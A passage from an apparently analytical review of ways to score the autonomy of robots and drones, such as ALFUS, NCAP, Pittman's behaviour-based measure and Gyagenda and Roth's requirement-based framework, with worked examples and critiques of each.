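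New scales and models continued to appear after the report. Wheeler (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy*, proposed one for Australia's defence department with four factors: the system's technical specification, the complexity of the mission, the context of use, and trust. Wheeler relates trust to an operator's perception of what a system can do, so a training course that made operators more confident could change the assessment without changing the machine. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them from the drone maker Exyn Technologies, proposed levels for aerial robots and admitted that this was "yet another level definition". They wanted the industry to agree on one definition, and said that defining the environment in which a robot will be able to fly was among the biggest challenges.

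### Official use in 2025 and 2026

International standards bodies still favour levels. The final draft of ISO's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* sets out six, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), based on the roles of human and machine. ISO lists the draft as in the approval phase. The levels resemble SAE's driving levels much more than ALFUS, which has separate axes for the mission and environment. The title covers only a drone's flight controls, but ISO's abstract applies the levels to the unmanned aircraft system. A buyer could easily think a level 5 drone also plans its mission and interprets its own images.

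Aviation law in Britain and the European Union instead uses a yes-or-no definition. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation on the law in England and Wales, quotes the British version, which defines an autonomous operation as one in which an uncrewed aircraft operates without a remote pilot being able to intervene. A drone that flies for a year without a command is not autonomous under this definition if a pilot could have stepped in. The definition separates unsupervised aircraft from the rest but groups closely supervised aircraft with continuously steered ones.

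*Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones* (Nawaz, 2024) criticises the EU's approach as all-or-nothing, and argues that it makes better safety regulation harder and fits poorly with the EU's rules on artificial intelligence. The criticism is fair if the rules need to distinguish between degrees of supervision. For liability, though, whether someone could have prevented an accident may matter more than how often they normally intervene. Liability is one of the main subjects of the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2026), which recommends legal reforms so that autonomous aircraft can operate lawfully and as safely as crewed ones.

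Some regulators consider risk without a scale of autonomy. *Trust and Safety* (2021) reports that Australia's civil aviation authority applied its requirements for remotely piloted aircraft to all unmanned aircraft "without reference to level of autonomy", although anyone releasing an autonomous aircraft needed its approval. The authority had adopted an international method for assessing the risk of each operation. In an undated working paper, *Autonomy and Automation*, the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel recommended leaving autonomy out of its work and describing automation by the particular system, task and context, though it still planned to develop levels of automation.

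Under Issue 9 of the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1600*, several features could put a British military aircraft in the "Certified" category, including certain automatic or autonomous systems, carrying people and flying over densely populated areas. An aircraft could therefore enter that category because of where it flew, even if a pilot steered it throughout. Issue 10 replaced Issue 9 in November 2025.

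There is much less evidence that militaries use ALFUS today. An article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, uses the three ALFUS axes to illustrate how a mission affects the autonomy a machine needs. But it draws partly on a 2014 symposium and doesn't show that NATO forces currently rate machines this way. It also says that all three axes determine the "autonomy level", a sense of the term that the ALFUS group had already abandoned.

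The US Air Force, where Clough's chart began, had still not settled how to define autonomy twenty years later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank, urged the service to set common definitions so that the people who write requirements and the engineers who meet them wouldn't work at cross-purposes. The ALFUS group had taken on the same job in 2003, and SAE no longer regularly reviews the resulting vocabulary.

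## Scoring the machine alone, or its visible behaviour

An ALFUS assessor has to see a machine work on every type of mission and in every type of environment that the score covers. Testing eight kinds of inspection in six kinds of tunnel, with ten runs of each combination, would take 480 runs per vehicle. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011), in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, criticised existing models for ground vehicles because they needed extensive operational testing and gave a result only for a specific mission and environment. They proposed testing the vehicle's components instead and combining the results into a Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP), which does not depend on mission or environment. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, extended the idea to unmanned systems in general.

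NCAP avoids two of the five ALFUS drawbacks that roboticlab.eu lists, because it has no missions to decompose or test. It still needs scoring scales and a way to combine the scores.

### Four layers and four levels

NCAP divides a machine into four layers: perception, modelling, planning and execution. The tunnel vehicle perceives the passage with its camera, models it by building a map, plans a route round rubble and executes the plan by driving along that route. The table gives the resulting levels, as *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes them.

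| Level | What the machine does itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Senses | A drone with several cameras that a person steers throughout |
| 1 | Also builds a model | A drone that detects objects in its images but still needs steering |
| 2 | Also plans | A drone that works out paths and lets a person choose one |
| 3 | Also carries out the plan | A drone that needs no human input during its mission |

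Each layer of the ladder is supposed to build on the one before, but this isn't true of every robot. A simple robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall has no map and no plan. It is at level 0 if judged by its layers, but it cleans the room without any human input, which is the test for level 3.

According to roboticlab.eu, NCAP also gives a machine that fails its mission completely, but without help, the same level as one that succeeds. This is reasonable if autonomy means independence from people, because a machine can be bad at its job without being dependent. A buyer then needs a second number for how good the machine is, which NCAP takes from the components.

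The definition of level 3 mentions a mission, so it is harder to reconcile with a score that has no context. A drone might need no input while it follows a car across open country, but a lot of input inside a building. An assessor who rates the drone without specifying a mission still has to assume one.

### Seven drones

In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Hertel, Donald and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell applied NCAP to seven small drones, labelled A to G to hide their identities. Drones A, D and E reached level 3, B reached level 1, and C, F and G were at level 0. The letters may not refer to the same drones as those in the later ALFUS-based flight tests by Donald and colleagues.

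The evidence for these levels was a list of each drone's capabilities. D reached level 3 because it could navigate autonomously, stay inside a set boundary, track a target and return home. Having these abilities doesn't mean D would finish searching a building without help.

For the component score, Hertel and colleagues chose ten features: flight time, charging time, video resolution, field of view, range, thermal camera resolution, weight, top speed, number of sensors and number of pre-programmed "smart" behaviours. The figures apparently came from the makers' published specifications, which are weaker evidence than component tests. The count of three sensors for A also looks wrong, because the list behind its autonomy level names five: two colour cameras, a thermal camera, a laser scanner and a GPS receiver.

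Most of the ten features describe how good a drone is as an aircraft or a camera. Only the smart behaviours seem directly related to autonomy, and their number doesn't rise with the level. C is at level 0 and has five of them, while A is at level 3 and has two.

The features have different units, so an assessor has to put them on a common scale before adding them. NCAP doesn't specify how, and Hertel and colleagues tried four ways: dividing by the largest value, dividing by the sum, rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, and measuring each drone's distance from the average in standard deviations (the z-score). They also tried a weighted product, which raises each feature to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The table gives each drone's rank with equal weights.

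| Drone | Level | Largest value | Sum | 0 to 1 | z-score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

With the same data and weights, drone B ranked last or second to last under four methods but second under the z-score. A second set of weights, which gave 30 per cent to smart behaviours and 15 per cent to the number of sensors, changed the ranks of most of the drones again. Drone E came first in every version, so a buyer could trust that result, at least for this choice of features.

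### Combining the level with the component score

The original NCAP simply adds the level and the component score. Hertel and colleagues object that the two are very different kinds of measure, since the level sorts machines into classes and the component score is a quantity. They plot the level on one axis and the component score on the other, and define a machine's autonomy as its distance from the point where both are zero:

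$$\text{Autonomy distance} = \sqrt{\text{level}^2 + \text{component score}^2}$$

They prefer the weighted product for the component score because a change of units doesn't affect its ranking. For example, recording range in kilometres instead of metres multiplies every drone's product by the same factor. With the second set of weights, which gives range a weight of 0.05, that factor is $1000^{-0.05}$, or about 0.71. But the level stays the same, so the distance does depend on the units. The last two columns of the table show the distances calculated from the published scores, first with range in metres, as in the original data, and then in kilometres.

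| Drone | Level | Product | Distance, range in metres | Distance, range in kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 8.51 | 9.02 | 6.73 |
| D | 3 | 5.36 | 6.14 | 4.84 |
| F | 0 | 5.01 | 5.01 | 3.55 |
| B | 1 | 4.66 | 4.77 | 3.45 |
| C | 0 | 4.51 | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| G | 0 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 3.11 |
| A | 3 | 3.17 | 4.36 | 3.75 |

A ranks last of the seven for autonomy when range is measured in metres, but third when it is measured in kilometres. The ranking in metres puts it behind four drones that a person has to steer, even though NCAP classes A as fully autonomous.

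Simple addition works better here, as long as the component score stays below 1. When Hertel and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value and use equal weights, A's component score is 0.18 and F's is 0.39. The totals are 3.18 and 0.39, where the digit before the decimal point is the level and the rest is the component score. A steered drone therefore can't score higher than an independent one, however long its battery lasts.

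However, dividing by the largest value makes each score depend on the other machines in the group. The longest flight time among the seven is 50 minutes. Adding an eighth drone that could fly for 100 minutes would halve every other drone's credit for flight time. The sum of normalised features therefore fails Hertel and colleagues' own requirement that a score have an absolute meaning. Reporting the level and the component data side by side would avoid both problems, but would not give a single ranking.

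### Can a score without context help a buyer?

Durst and colleagues wanted a simple number for what a vehicle can do, based on tests of the platform alone. If component tests could provide that number, one set of tests would serve every buyer, including those with missions nobody had foreseen. This is a decent argument for using component tests to screen vehicles. A city with forty candidates can't send them all through its tunnels, but it could use the tests to rule out those that can't build a map.

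But component results don't determine how well the whole machine will work. Suppose each of the tunnel vehicle's four layers works correctly on 95 per cent of stretches. If all four fail on the same dusty stretches, the vehicle gets through 95 per cent of all stretches. If they always fail on different stretches, it gets through only 80 per cent, and if the failures are independent, about 81 per cent. The component tests give the same results in all three cases, so only a test of the complete vehicle can distinguish between them.

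The larger problem is that a buyer needs a machine for a particular job. Vehicle A might have level 3 autonomy and excellent sensors but stop working in 5 centimetres of water, while vehicle B is waterproof but needs a person to steer it. NCAP ranks A higher, but a city whose tunnels flood should buy B. According to roboticlab.eu, the major drawback of both ALFUS and NCAP is that they give a user with several machines no simple answer about which is best for a mission. The user also can't work out how much performance would change if the same machine ran at a different level of autonomy.

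NCAP's inventors seem to have accepted this. Three years after the first paper, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) wrote in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* that the field had not validated and adopted any one measure of autonomy. They argued that military users in particular needed a simple metric based on the machine's mission. Their Mission Performance Potential predicts the best performance a machine can achieve on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. It keeps NCAP's separation of level from performance but makes the mission part of the measure again.

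According to roboticlab.eu, performance under the new model can fall as autonomy rises, and the same machine can do well on one mission and badly on another. For example, the tunnel vehicle might photograph 95 of 100 cracks when an operator chooses among its proposed routes, and 80 when it chooses the route itself. The city would then get photographs of 15 fewer cracks at the higher level of autonomy, and those photographs may or may not be worth the operator's time.

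Durst and colleagues calculated this potential for a target-tracking drone and compared it with field tests of the same drone. This is the right kind of check because field results can prove a prediction wrong. But a method meant for all unmanned systems would need many such comparisons across different machines and missions, especially ones that test whether it can predict which of two machines will do better.

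The Lowell researchers also tested drones in context. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) and the *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) both include the ALFUS-based scoring that Donald and colleagues used in their flight tests. The data report describes the method as usable for any small-drone mission. In that report, a drone also gets a higher value on the human independence axis if it can perform more difficult tasks, which mixes difficulty with independence. Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel's *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) covers later tests in dense urban environments. The US Army centre that sponsored this work also sponsored the NCAP study of the seven drones, so it funded both a context-free score and the operational testing that the score was intended to replace.

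### Inferring autonomy from behaviour

Component tests require access to the machine. A soldier who sees an unfamiliar drone, or an investigator who films someone else's vehicle, doesn't have that access. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that existing measures rely on knowing a system's goals and capabilities, so they can be used only during design or testing. A score from the design stage also can't show whether a machine in use behaves more or less autonomously than its designers intended.

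Pittman builds on an earlier measure by Meakin, which takes the number of changes in a machine's environment, subtracts the number of times a supervisor interacted with the machine, and divides the result by the number of changes. With 50 changes and 5 interactions, the score is 0.9. This score is hard to work out from visible behaviour alone, because an outsider might be able to count the changes but usually can't see the interactions.

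Pittman instead compares the machine's actions with a person's, using a lookup table of human behaviour recorded in advance. In the paper's only example, the table records a left turn as a speed, a duration and an angle. Each table is specific to a type of machine, so a table of car turns doesn't apply to a drone.

The human actions from the table form a sequence $H_a$ and the observed actions a sequence $O_a$. With $t$ as the time step and $T$ as the total observation time, the level of autonomy $L$ is:

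$$L \equiv \epsilon\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} H_a,\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} O_a\right)$$

Actions aren't numbers, so the summation signs presumably mean joining the actions in order. The function $\epsilon$ is an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart. A distance below 2 gives level 1, a distance from 2 to 2.9 gives level 2, and so on up to level 5, for distances from 5 to 5.9. The levels follow SAE's driving scale but omit its level 0, so a car that a person steers the whole time still gets at least level 1.

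Suppose a human driver in the table turns left, turns right and goes straight on, while the observed car turns right, turns left and goes straight on. Two substitutions make the sequences equal, so the distance is 2 and the car is at level 2. If both repeat their patterns, the distance is 4 and the car is at level 4. The level doubles only because the observer has watched for longer. Dividing the distance by the number of actions would fix this, giving 67 per cent in both cases, but the formula doesn't do so.

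The observer in the example also needs to know the car's destination to tell what a person would have done in its place, since the car may have turned right because it was going somewhere else. But the measure is meant for cases where the goal is unknown.

Pittman's algorithm has further problems. It records an observed action only if the human table contains it, so it discards a manoeuvre that no human pilot could fly, which ought to be the best evidence of unhuman behaviour. It then calculates the distance only if the human and observed sets of actions are equivalent. "Equivalent" must mean that both sets contain the same kinds of action, as in the example above, because if they had to contain the same actions in the same order, the distance would always be zero. Even then, the algorithm treats a gentle left turn and a violent one as the same, unless the edit distance also counts the difference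 between them.

### Does unlike a human mean autonomous?

The measure rests on the assumption that the less a machine behaves like a person, the more autonomous it is. This assumption has exceptions in both directions. Engineers train many robots on examples of human behaviour, and a self-driving car that had learned to drive exactly like a careful person would get the lowest level. A remotely driven car whose video arrives half a second late might weave and brake at odd moments and get a high level, as might a car with a broken steering sensor.

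Pittman presents the result as a minimum level, because a machine may be capable of more than an observer sees. But the result can also be too high. A drone at level 4 on this scale may have no autonomy at all if a person is controlling it.

Pictures of a machine's movements probably can't show who is controlling it. A radio receiver could help, because continuous steering by radio needs a continuous signal, and an observer who detected no traffic would have some reason to rule out radio teleoperation. This would be a version of the bandwidth measure, and it would share the limitation that a lack of traffic doesn't distinguish a machine that replans from one that repeats a stored route.

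Pittman calls the proposal a theoretical construct and reports no test on real machines. The paper also says that the measure depends on good sensor data, that an adversary could feed it misleading behaviour, and that the instrument observing the machine has to be the same one that recorded the human table. A fairly inexpensive first test would be to film fifty vehicles on the same route, half of them steered remotely and half driving themselves, and check whether the scores separate the two groups. If the scores didn't, a finer scale of levels would be pointless.

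### Access, timing and omissions

The two approaches need different information and produce their results at different times.

| | NCAP | Pittman's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The machine's components and software, or detailed specifications | A view of the machine, and a table of human behaviour |
| When it gives a result | Before any mission | After a period of observation |
| Result | Level 0 to 3 and a component score | Minimum level, 1 to 5 |
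| What it leaves out | The mission, the surroundings and the help people actually give | The machine's goal, its design and any hidden operator |
| Trials | Includes seven small drones | None on real machines |

NCAP is the more usable of the two because its levels correspond to abilities an engineer can inspect. If a supplier claims the tunnel vehicle plans its own routes, the city can ask to see the planner work. Pittman's measure covers cases NCAP can't, such as a hostile drone whose software isn't available for inspection, but the measure's central assumption may well be wrong.

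Few buyers are in the position of Pittman's observer. A city can require access to the vehicle's logs in the contract, and the logs record which commands came from a person and which from the software. The city could then check whether a vehicle that reached level 3 in bench tests still plans its own routes after six months in the tunnels, or whether the operators have gone back to steering it.

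## Scoring a robot against the requirements of its task

The NCAP rating of a robot's sensors and software doesn't take into account how good they need to be for a particular task. Gyagenda and Roth list the capabilities a task requires, set a maximum error and response time for each, and compare the robot with those limits.

### From job skills to robot capabilities

Gyagenda and Roth reason that robots ultimately replace skilled workers, so they borrow from a 1946 book on job evaluation. In the book, a job's skills have a weight of 50 per cent, responsibility 25, effort 15 and working conditions 10. For robots, these become capability, reliability, responsiveness and environmental complexity. The final formula doesn't use the percentages or include a separate score for the environment. Instead, a harder environment means stricter limits. For example, a car in a lane 3.6 metres wide might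 have to follow the lane to within 20 per cent of its width, or 72 centimetres, in an easier environment and to within 4 per cent, or about 14 centimetres, in a harder one.

A limit of 14 centimetres is the same for every vehicle. This avoids a recurring problem in ALFUS, where a tunnel's complexity can depend on which vehicle enters it.

A requisite capability is one a robot needs to complete its task. Auxiliary capabilities make the robot more versatile or robust, but they don't count towards the score. The requisite capabilities for inspecting infrastructure are localisation, motion control, path following, communication, motion planning and object detection. Object recognition is classed as auxiliary, though a city that wants its tunnel vehicle to tell cracks from stains might consider it requisite.

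The revised list for delivery robots is more worrying because it leaves out collision avoidance, which Gyagenda and Roth included in 2023, and treats object detection as auxiliary. They may regard avoiding obstacles as part of motion planning, but an assessor who took the list literally could still pass a delivery robot that can't detect a child.

### Two ratios and five levels

The framework measures error by its variance, the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. For each capability:

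$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{\text{required variance}}{\text{actual variance}} \qquad \text{Responsiveness} = \frac{\text{required response time}}{\text{actual response time}}$$

Suppose the city allows the tunnel vehicle a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in its position and a response time of 0.2 seconds. A vehicle that achieves 5 centimetres and 0.1 seconds has a responsiveness of 2 and a reliability of 4, because reliability compares variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. If a vehicle misses a limit, even by a millimetre, the corresponding ratio becomes 0.

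A robot passes if both ratios are at least 1 for every required capability. Where the limits differ from place to place, the results determine the robot's level of autonomy.

| Level | Meaning | Example for the tunnel vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unconditional full autonomy | Meets every limit in all the city's tunnels |
| 3 | Conditional on responsiveness | Accurate enough everywhere, too slow for some tunnels |
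| 2 | Conditional on reliability | Fast enough everywhere, too inaccurate for some tunnels |
| 1 | Conditional on both | Too slow for some tunnels and too inaccurate for some |
| 0 | External control or supervision | Has an operator who can step in |

Gyagenda and Roth call this scale ordinal in one place and interval in another. Only "ordinal" is defensible, since nothing makes the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 3 to 4. Even the order is debatable, because the scale ranks a vehicle that is too slow for some tunnels above one that is too inaccurate for some, and a city might rank them the other way round.

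The level shows where a robot meets the minimum. The degree of autonomy ($D$) shows by how much it exceeds the minimum. For $n$ requisite capabilities:

$$D = \frac{n^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\text{reliability}_i \times \text{responsiveness}_i}}$$

This is $n$ times the harmonic mean of the products, an average that low values pull down strongly. A robot that only just meets every limit has a sum of $n$ and therefore a degree of $n$.

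### Two invented cars

Gyagenda and Roth demonstrate the framework with two arbitrary vehicles, A and B, in a world that has only motorways and built-up areas. Their table gives an alert limit, which is the largest acceptable error, and a protection level, which is a bound that the vehicle's error should almost never exceed. Each is the same multiple of its own standard deviation, so the square of their ratio is the ratio of the variances. For detection and planning, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success.

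The cars' control systems must update 150 times per second. A's updates 200 times and B's 160. Detection and planning must run 10 times per second, and they run 20 times in A and 15 in B. On motorways, A's longitudinal position has a reliability of (1.40/1.00)², or 1.96, and a responsiveness of 200/150, or 1.33. Their product is 2.61, and its reciprocal is 0.383. The last two columns below give these reciprocals for motorways. The totals use unrounded values.

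| Capability | Motorway limit | Built-up limit | A | B | A's reciprocal | B's reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal position | 1.40 m | 0.29 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m | 0.383 | 0.011 |
| Lateral position | 0.57 m | 0.29 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 0.208 | 0.065 |
| Heading | 1.5° | 0.5° | 1.0° | 0.3° | 0.333 | 0.038 |
| Longitudinal speed | 4.1 km/h | 3.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 0.178 | 0.223 |
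| Lateral speed | 1.0 km/h | 1.4 km/h | 0.7 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 0.368 | 0.938 |
| Object detection | 95% | 95% | 98% | 96% | 0.206 | 0.539 |
| Local path planning | 95% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 0.104 | 0.275 |
| Total | | | | | 1.780 | 2.088 |

A's degree of autonomy on motorways is 49/1.780, or 27.5, and B's is 49/2.088, or 23.5. B scores lower although its longitudinal position error is less than a sixth of A's. B's lateral speed error is exactly at the limit, and that capability contributes 45 per cent of its total. If B matched A's lateral speed error of 0.7 km/h, its score would rise to 30.4. Eliminating its longitudinal position error would raise the score only to 23.6.

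Giving weak capabilities so much influence is sensible, because an ordinary average can let good planning mask poor perception, as happens with some ALFUS scores. But the cut-off is abrupt. If B's lateral speed error were 1.01 km/h instead of 1.0, B would fail on motorways and drop from level 4 to level 2.

In built-up areas, B passes with a score of 19.2. A fails on longitudinal position, heading and lateral position, the last by one centimetre, and so is at level 2. B is therefore the better choice for a buyer who needs a car for city streets, despite A's higher motorway score. The framework connects the result to a place where someone wants to use the car, which a single overall number can't do. Anyone with the table can also recalculate all three published scores, which ALFUS doesn't allow.

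### Where the limits come from

The scores are only as good as the limits they are based on. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) derives the position and heading limits from an allowable rate of failure per hour, calculating how much error a car can tolerate given US lane widths, road curvature and permitted vehicle sizes. This method is a good model for a regulator, because anyone who disagrees with a limit can see which assumption to challenge.

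However, Reid and colleagues set their limits for localisation, which is how accurately a car estimates its position, but Gyagenda and Roth apply them to position control, which is how closely it follows its intended line. If a car's estimate of its lateral position is off by 50 centimetres and it also steers 50 centimetres off its intended line, it could be a metre out, even though each error is within the motorway limit of 57 centimetres.

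The limit on longitudinal speed error has a weaker basis. It applies the 3 per cent tolerance of traffic speed sensors on German roads to a speed of 137 km/h, which gives 4.1 km/h. The accuracy of a roadside sensor has little bearing on how large a speed error makes a car dangerous. The update rate is better justified. At 130 km/h, a car that updates 26 times per second travels 1.4 metres between updates, which uses up the whole limit on longitudinal position error. At 150 updates per second, it travels only 24 centimetres.

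Limits are harder to set for less orderly places. The framework's other example uses the rules of the Subterranean Challenge, in which the US defence research agency DARPA had robots explore unknown underground spaces. Teams had 60 minutes to find objects and report each position to within 5 metres. From these rules, Gyagenda and Roth could infer a limit for localisation, an interval of 10 seconds between map updates, and an allowable variance for detection. They left the limits for motion planning, motion control, communication and path tracking blank. The detection variances were 0.099 for the physical competition and 0.160 for the virtual one, which correspond to success rates of about 89 and 80 per cent.

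They object that teams could combine lower-level abilities however they liked, which might have endangered the surroundings. That safety concern is fair, but the same freedom let a team make up for a mediocre map with excellent detection. The city could similarly pay for cracks found and photographed, and set capability limits only where a failure could damage the tunnel.

Gyagenda and Roth say that manufacturers or regulators should set the limits, and developers should choose any technology that meets them. This works well for a regulator with the time and data to do what Reid and colleagues did, but badly if a supplier sets its own limits, because doubling the permitted error for every position and speed would quadruple all those reliabilities without any change to the robot.

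### Errors that variance misses

Variance measures how consistent a robot is, not how correct it is. Gyagenda and Roth chose it because a robot in use normally doesn't know the true value, so it can't calculate its actual error. They assume that errors average zero. A car that always drives a metre to the left of its intended line breaks this assumption, but its variance is still zero and its reliability is infinite.

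The rule for detection also passes a detector that misses almost everything. A detector that finds 98 per cent of objects has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196. One that finds only 2 per cent has the same variance, and therefore the same passing reliability of 2.4. Comparing failure rates would fix this. If 5 per cent of failures are allowed, the good detector's 2 per cent gives a ratio of 2.5, while the bad detector's 98 per cent gives about 0.05. The requirement also needs a unit, because missing 5 per cent of camera frames may be harmless if the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later, but missing 5 per cent of pedestrians is not.

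The framework also assumes that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in which large errors are extremely rare. It sets the protection level at 5.73 standard deviations, which should cover 99.999999 per cent of errors. Suppose a car's lateral error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, but one reading in 10,000 is wrong by 5 metres in either direction. The overall standard deviation is then about 7 centimetres and the protection level about 41 centimetres, which is within the 57-centimetre motorway limit. But at 150 readings per second, the car would misjudge its position by more than a lane's width about every 67 seconds.

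The formula also treats capabilities as independent, but in driving they aren't. A car travelling at 130 km/h and pointing 1 degree away from its lane moves sideways at about 2.3 km/h. Car A's heading error of 1 degree is within the heading limit, but if lateral speed means speed across the lane, an error of that size would exceed the 1.0 km/h limit on lateral speed. Gyagenda and Roth acknowledge that their assumptions of independent capabilities, Gaussian errors and a known environment may be impractical in some applications.

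Gyagenda and Roth partly address changing conditions by continuing to measure the robot's performance while it works. If dust raises the tunnel vehicle's position error above the limit, an integrity monitor triggers an alert, and the vehicle can stop safely or request supervision. This monitoring could be the most useful part of the framework, since a certificate issued last year doesn't show that a sensor still works today. But the monitor relies on the robot's own estimate of its error, which Gyagenda and Roth note can be overconfident. They suggest redundancy as a safeguard. The monitor also can't handle a failure of the whole system.

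### Old faults in a new form

Gyagenda and Roth's measure has several of the faults they find in earlier ones. They criticise the bandwidth measure for treating all commands as equally important, but their own basic formula gives every capability equal weight. They also offer a weighted version, but give no rule for choosing the weights. Doubling the weights for heading and the two position capabilities changes the motorway scores to 25.9 for A and 31.8 for B, which reverses the ranking.

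The score also depends on the number of capabilities. The lowest passing score is 7 with seven capabilities and 10 with ten, so a robot that barely manages a complicated job can outscore one that does better at a simpler job. An assessor could also raise A's score from 27.5 to 30.3 by splitting its heading control into two identical capabilities, say for left and right turns. ALFUS has a similar weakness when engineers divide missions into different numbers of subtasks. Dividing the score by $n$ would at least give every barely passing robot a 1.

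The degree of autonomy has a clearer meaning than an ALFUS score. A's 27.5 divided by 7 is 3.9, so A beats its requirements by an average factor of 3.9 in this particular sense. But the ratio between two scores doesn't necessarily measure how much more autonomous one car is than the other. In the first version of the formula, Gyagenda and Roth squared responsiveness and left out $n^2$. That version gave A 0.795 and B 0.576 on motorways, a lead of 38 per cent for A. The revised version gives A a lead of 17 per cent on the same data.

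They also claim that their metrics comply with Goodhart's law, unlike miles per disengagement. A fixed table of limits does make it harder to raise a score by choosing easy routes. But someone still has to choose where and when to measure the errors, and a supplier could choose a dry day. It could also raise the score by buying a faster processor. If A's control systems ran at 400 updates per second instead of 200, its score would rise from 27.5 to 46.9, even if its position, heading and speed errors stayed the same. A shorter delay has some value, but probably not enough to justify that increase.

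The new framework doesn't fully address their other complaints about disengagement rates either. It assumes 100 per cent availability, which its authors plan to change in later work, and none of its seven driving capabilities covers comfort. The list also omits the higher-level planner that decides which capability to use and when. A car could therefore meet all seven requirements and still enter a closed construction zone because it detects the barriers but doesn't recognise that they mark a closure.

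The largest gap concerns supervision. Gyagenda and Roth's ten-level chart separates remote control, continuous supervision and supervision on request, but the five-level chart they apply puts all three at level 0. A robotaxi that requests advice from a remote assistant once a month would presumably share that level with a remotely driven car. The five-level chart is only slightly better than the one unambiguous framework in the test on six aircraft, because it separates unsupervised machines from the rest but makes no further distinction about supervision.

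They defend the focus on full autonomy by arguing that human help hides how a vehicle would perform alone and makes it harder to assign liability. That justifies testing a robot without help, but most buyers still have to decide how many operators to hire. They would need to know the tunnel vehicle's operator time as well as any degree of autonomy it was assigned.

### Scoring success at the whole task

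Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered* (2021), also tie autonomy to a task, but they ask whether the whole robot succeeds, so nobody has to list its capabilities. An assessor specifies the possible situations, the goal and a time limit. Behaviour potential is the set of all the courses of events that the robot's software can produce in that time. Success potential is the subset that reaches the goal, and fulfilment compares the two sizes:

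$$\text{Fulfilment} = \frac{\text{size of success potential}}{\text{size of behaviour potential}}$$

Suppose the tunnel vehicle completes its inspection from 80 of 100 starting situations. Its fulfilment is 0.8, and a failure of the higher-level planner counts as much as a failure of the camera. But if the assessor adds 100 easy starting situations and the vehicle succeeds in all of them, its fulfilment rises to 0.9 although the vehicle has not changed, which is the same problem as with easy and hard miles.

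Fulfilment measures how little a robot needs to rely on others, and success potential measures how much it can do. A thermostat that always cools its room in time has a fulfilment of 1, but it can produce very few behaviours. The two measures therefore separate independence from capability, the two properties that made the washing machine an awkward case for ALFUS.

Goodrich and colleagues give robot 1 a higher level than robot 2 only if robot 1 succeeds in every case where robot 2 does, and in at least one more. They tested this rule on three control programs in a simulated grid of walls and passages, where the robot moved in its intended direction only 40 per cent of the time. The weakest program reached the goal in two of 50 trials. Both other programs failed in one of those two trials, so neither ranked above it. When chance plays such a large part, a single lucky run can prevent any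 ranking, and more trials make such a run more likely, so a buyer would learn more from the success rates.

Goodrich and colleagues treat human help in the opposite way from the bandwidth measure. Help that lets a robot reach more goals increases its success potential and so raises its level. But an operator who guides the tunnel vehicle may fail at other work, so they recommend looking at the robot, the human and the pair together.

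Other robots can help or hinder too. In 1,800 simulated runs, larger swarms brought a greater share of their robots to a goal when the space was open. With obstacles, the share fell from about 20 per cent for 50 robots to a few per cent for 200. Goodrich and colleagues think the obstacles broke up the network through which the robots shared the goal's location. The number of obstacles also grew in proportion to the swarm, so larger swarms had a harder task.

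### Measures in later robot trials

Gyagenda and Roth planned to follow up with a benchmark study of aerial and ground vehicles already in use. No published test of their framework on a real robot seems to have appeared since, and field researchers still use simpler measures.

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports the mean distance and mean time between interventions for walking robots that survey trees. These averages hide the fact that the safety operator tended to intervene often and briefly, but only in some parts of the missions. The paper also acknowledges that it is difficult to make specific claims about the system's autonomy, because both the conditions and the system changed between tests. Fixed limits for each kind of forest would help account for the changing conditions, but the team would then have to measure every capability against those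 limits, under trees where it is hard to establish a robot's true position.

*A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026) proposes an autonomy ratio for teams of robots in lunar and planetary field tests. The ratio is the same measure as Olsen and Goodrich's free time. The framework reports task success, localisation error and instrument placement error separately, so a mission planner can see when a robot needs little help but misplaces its drill, which a combined score might not show.

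A list of requisite capabilities is harder to write when the robot has to work out what needs doing. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) sets four household jobs, such as tidying a room or preparing dinner, without giving the robot a list of tasks. The main score is progress across all the checkpoints in a job. Separate scores measure the share of tasks the robot started (its coverage), its progress on those tasks, how often it recovered from physical failures, and how much time it spent without making progress. If a room needs five things done and the robot finishes one but never starts the others, its coverage is 20 per cent and its progress on the tasks it started is 100 per cent.
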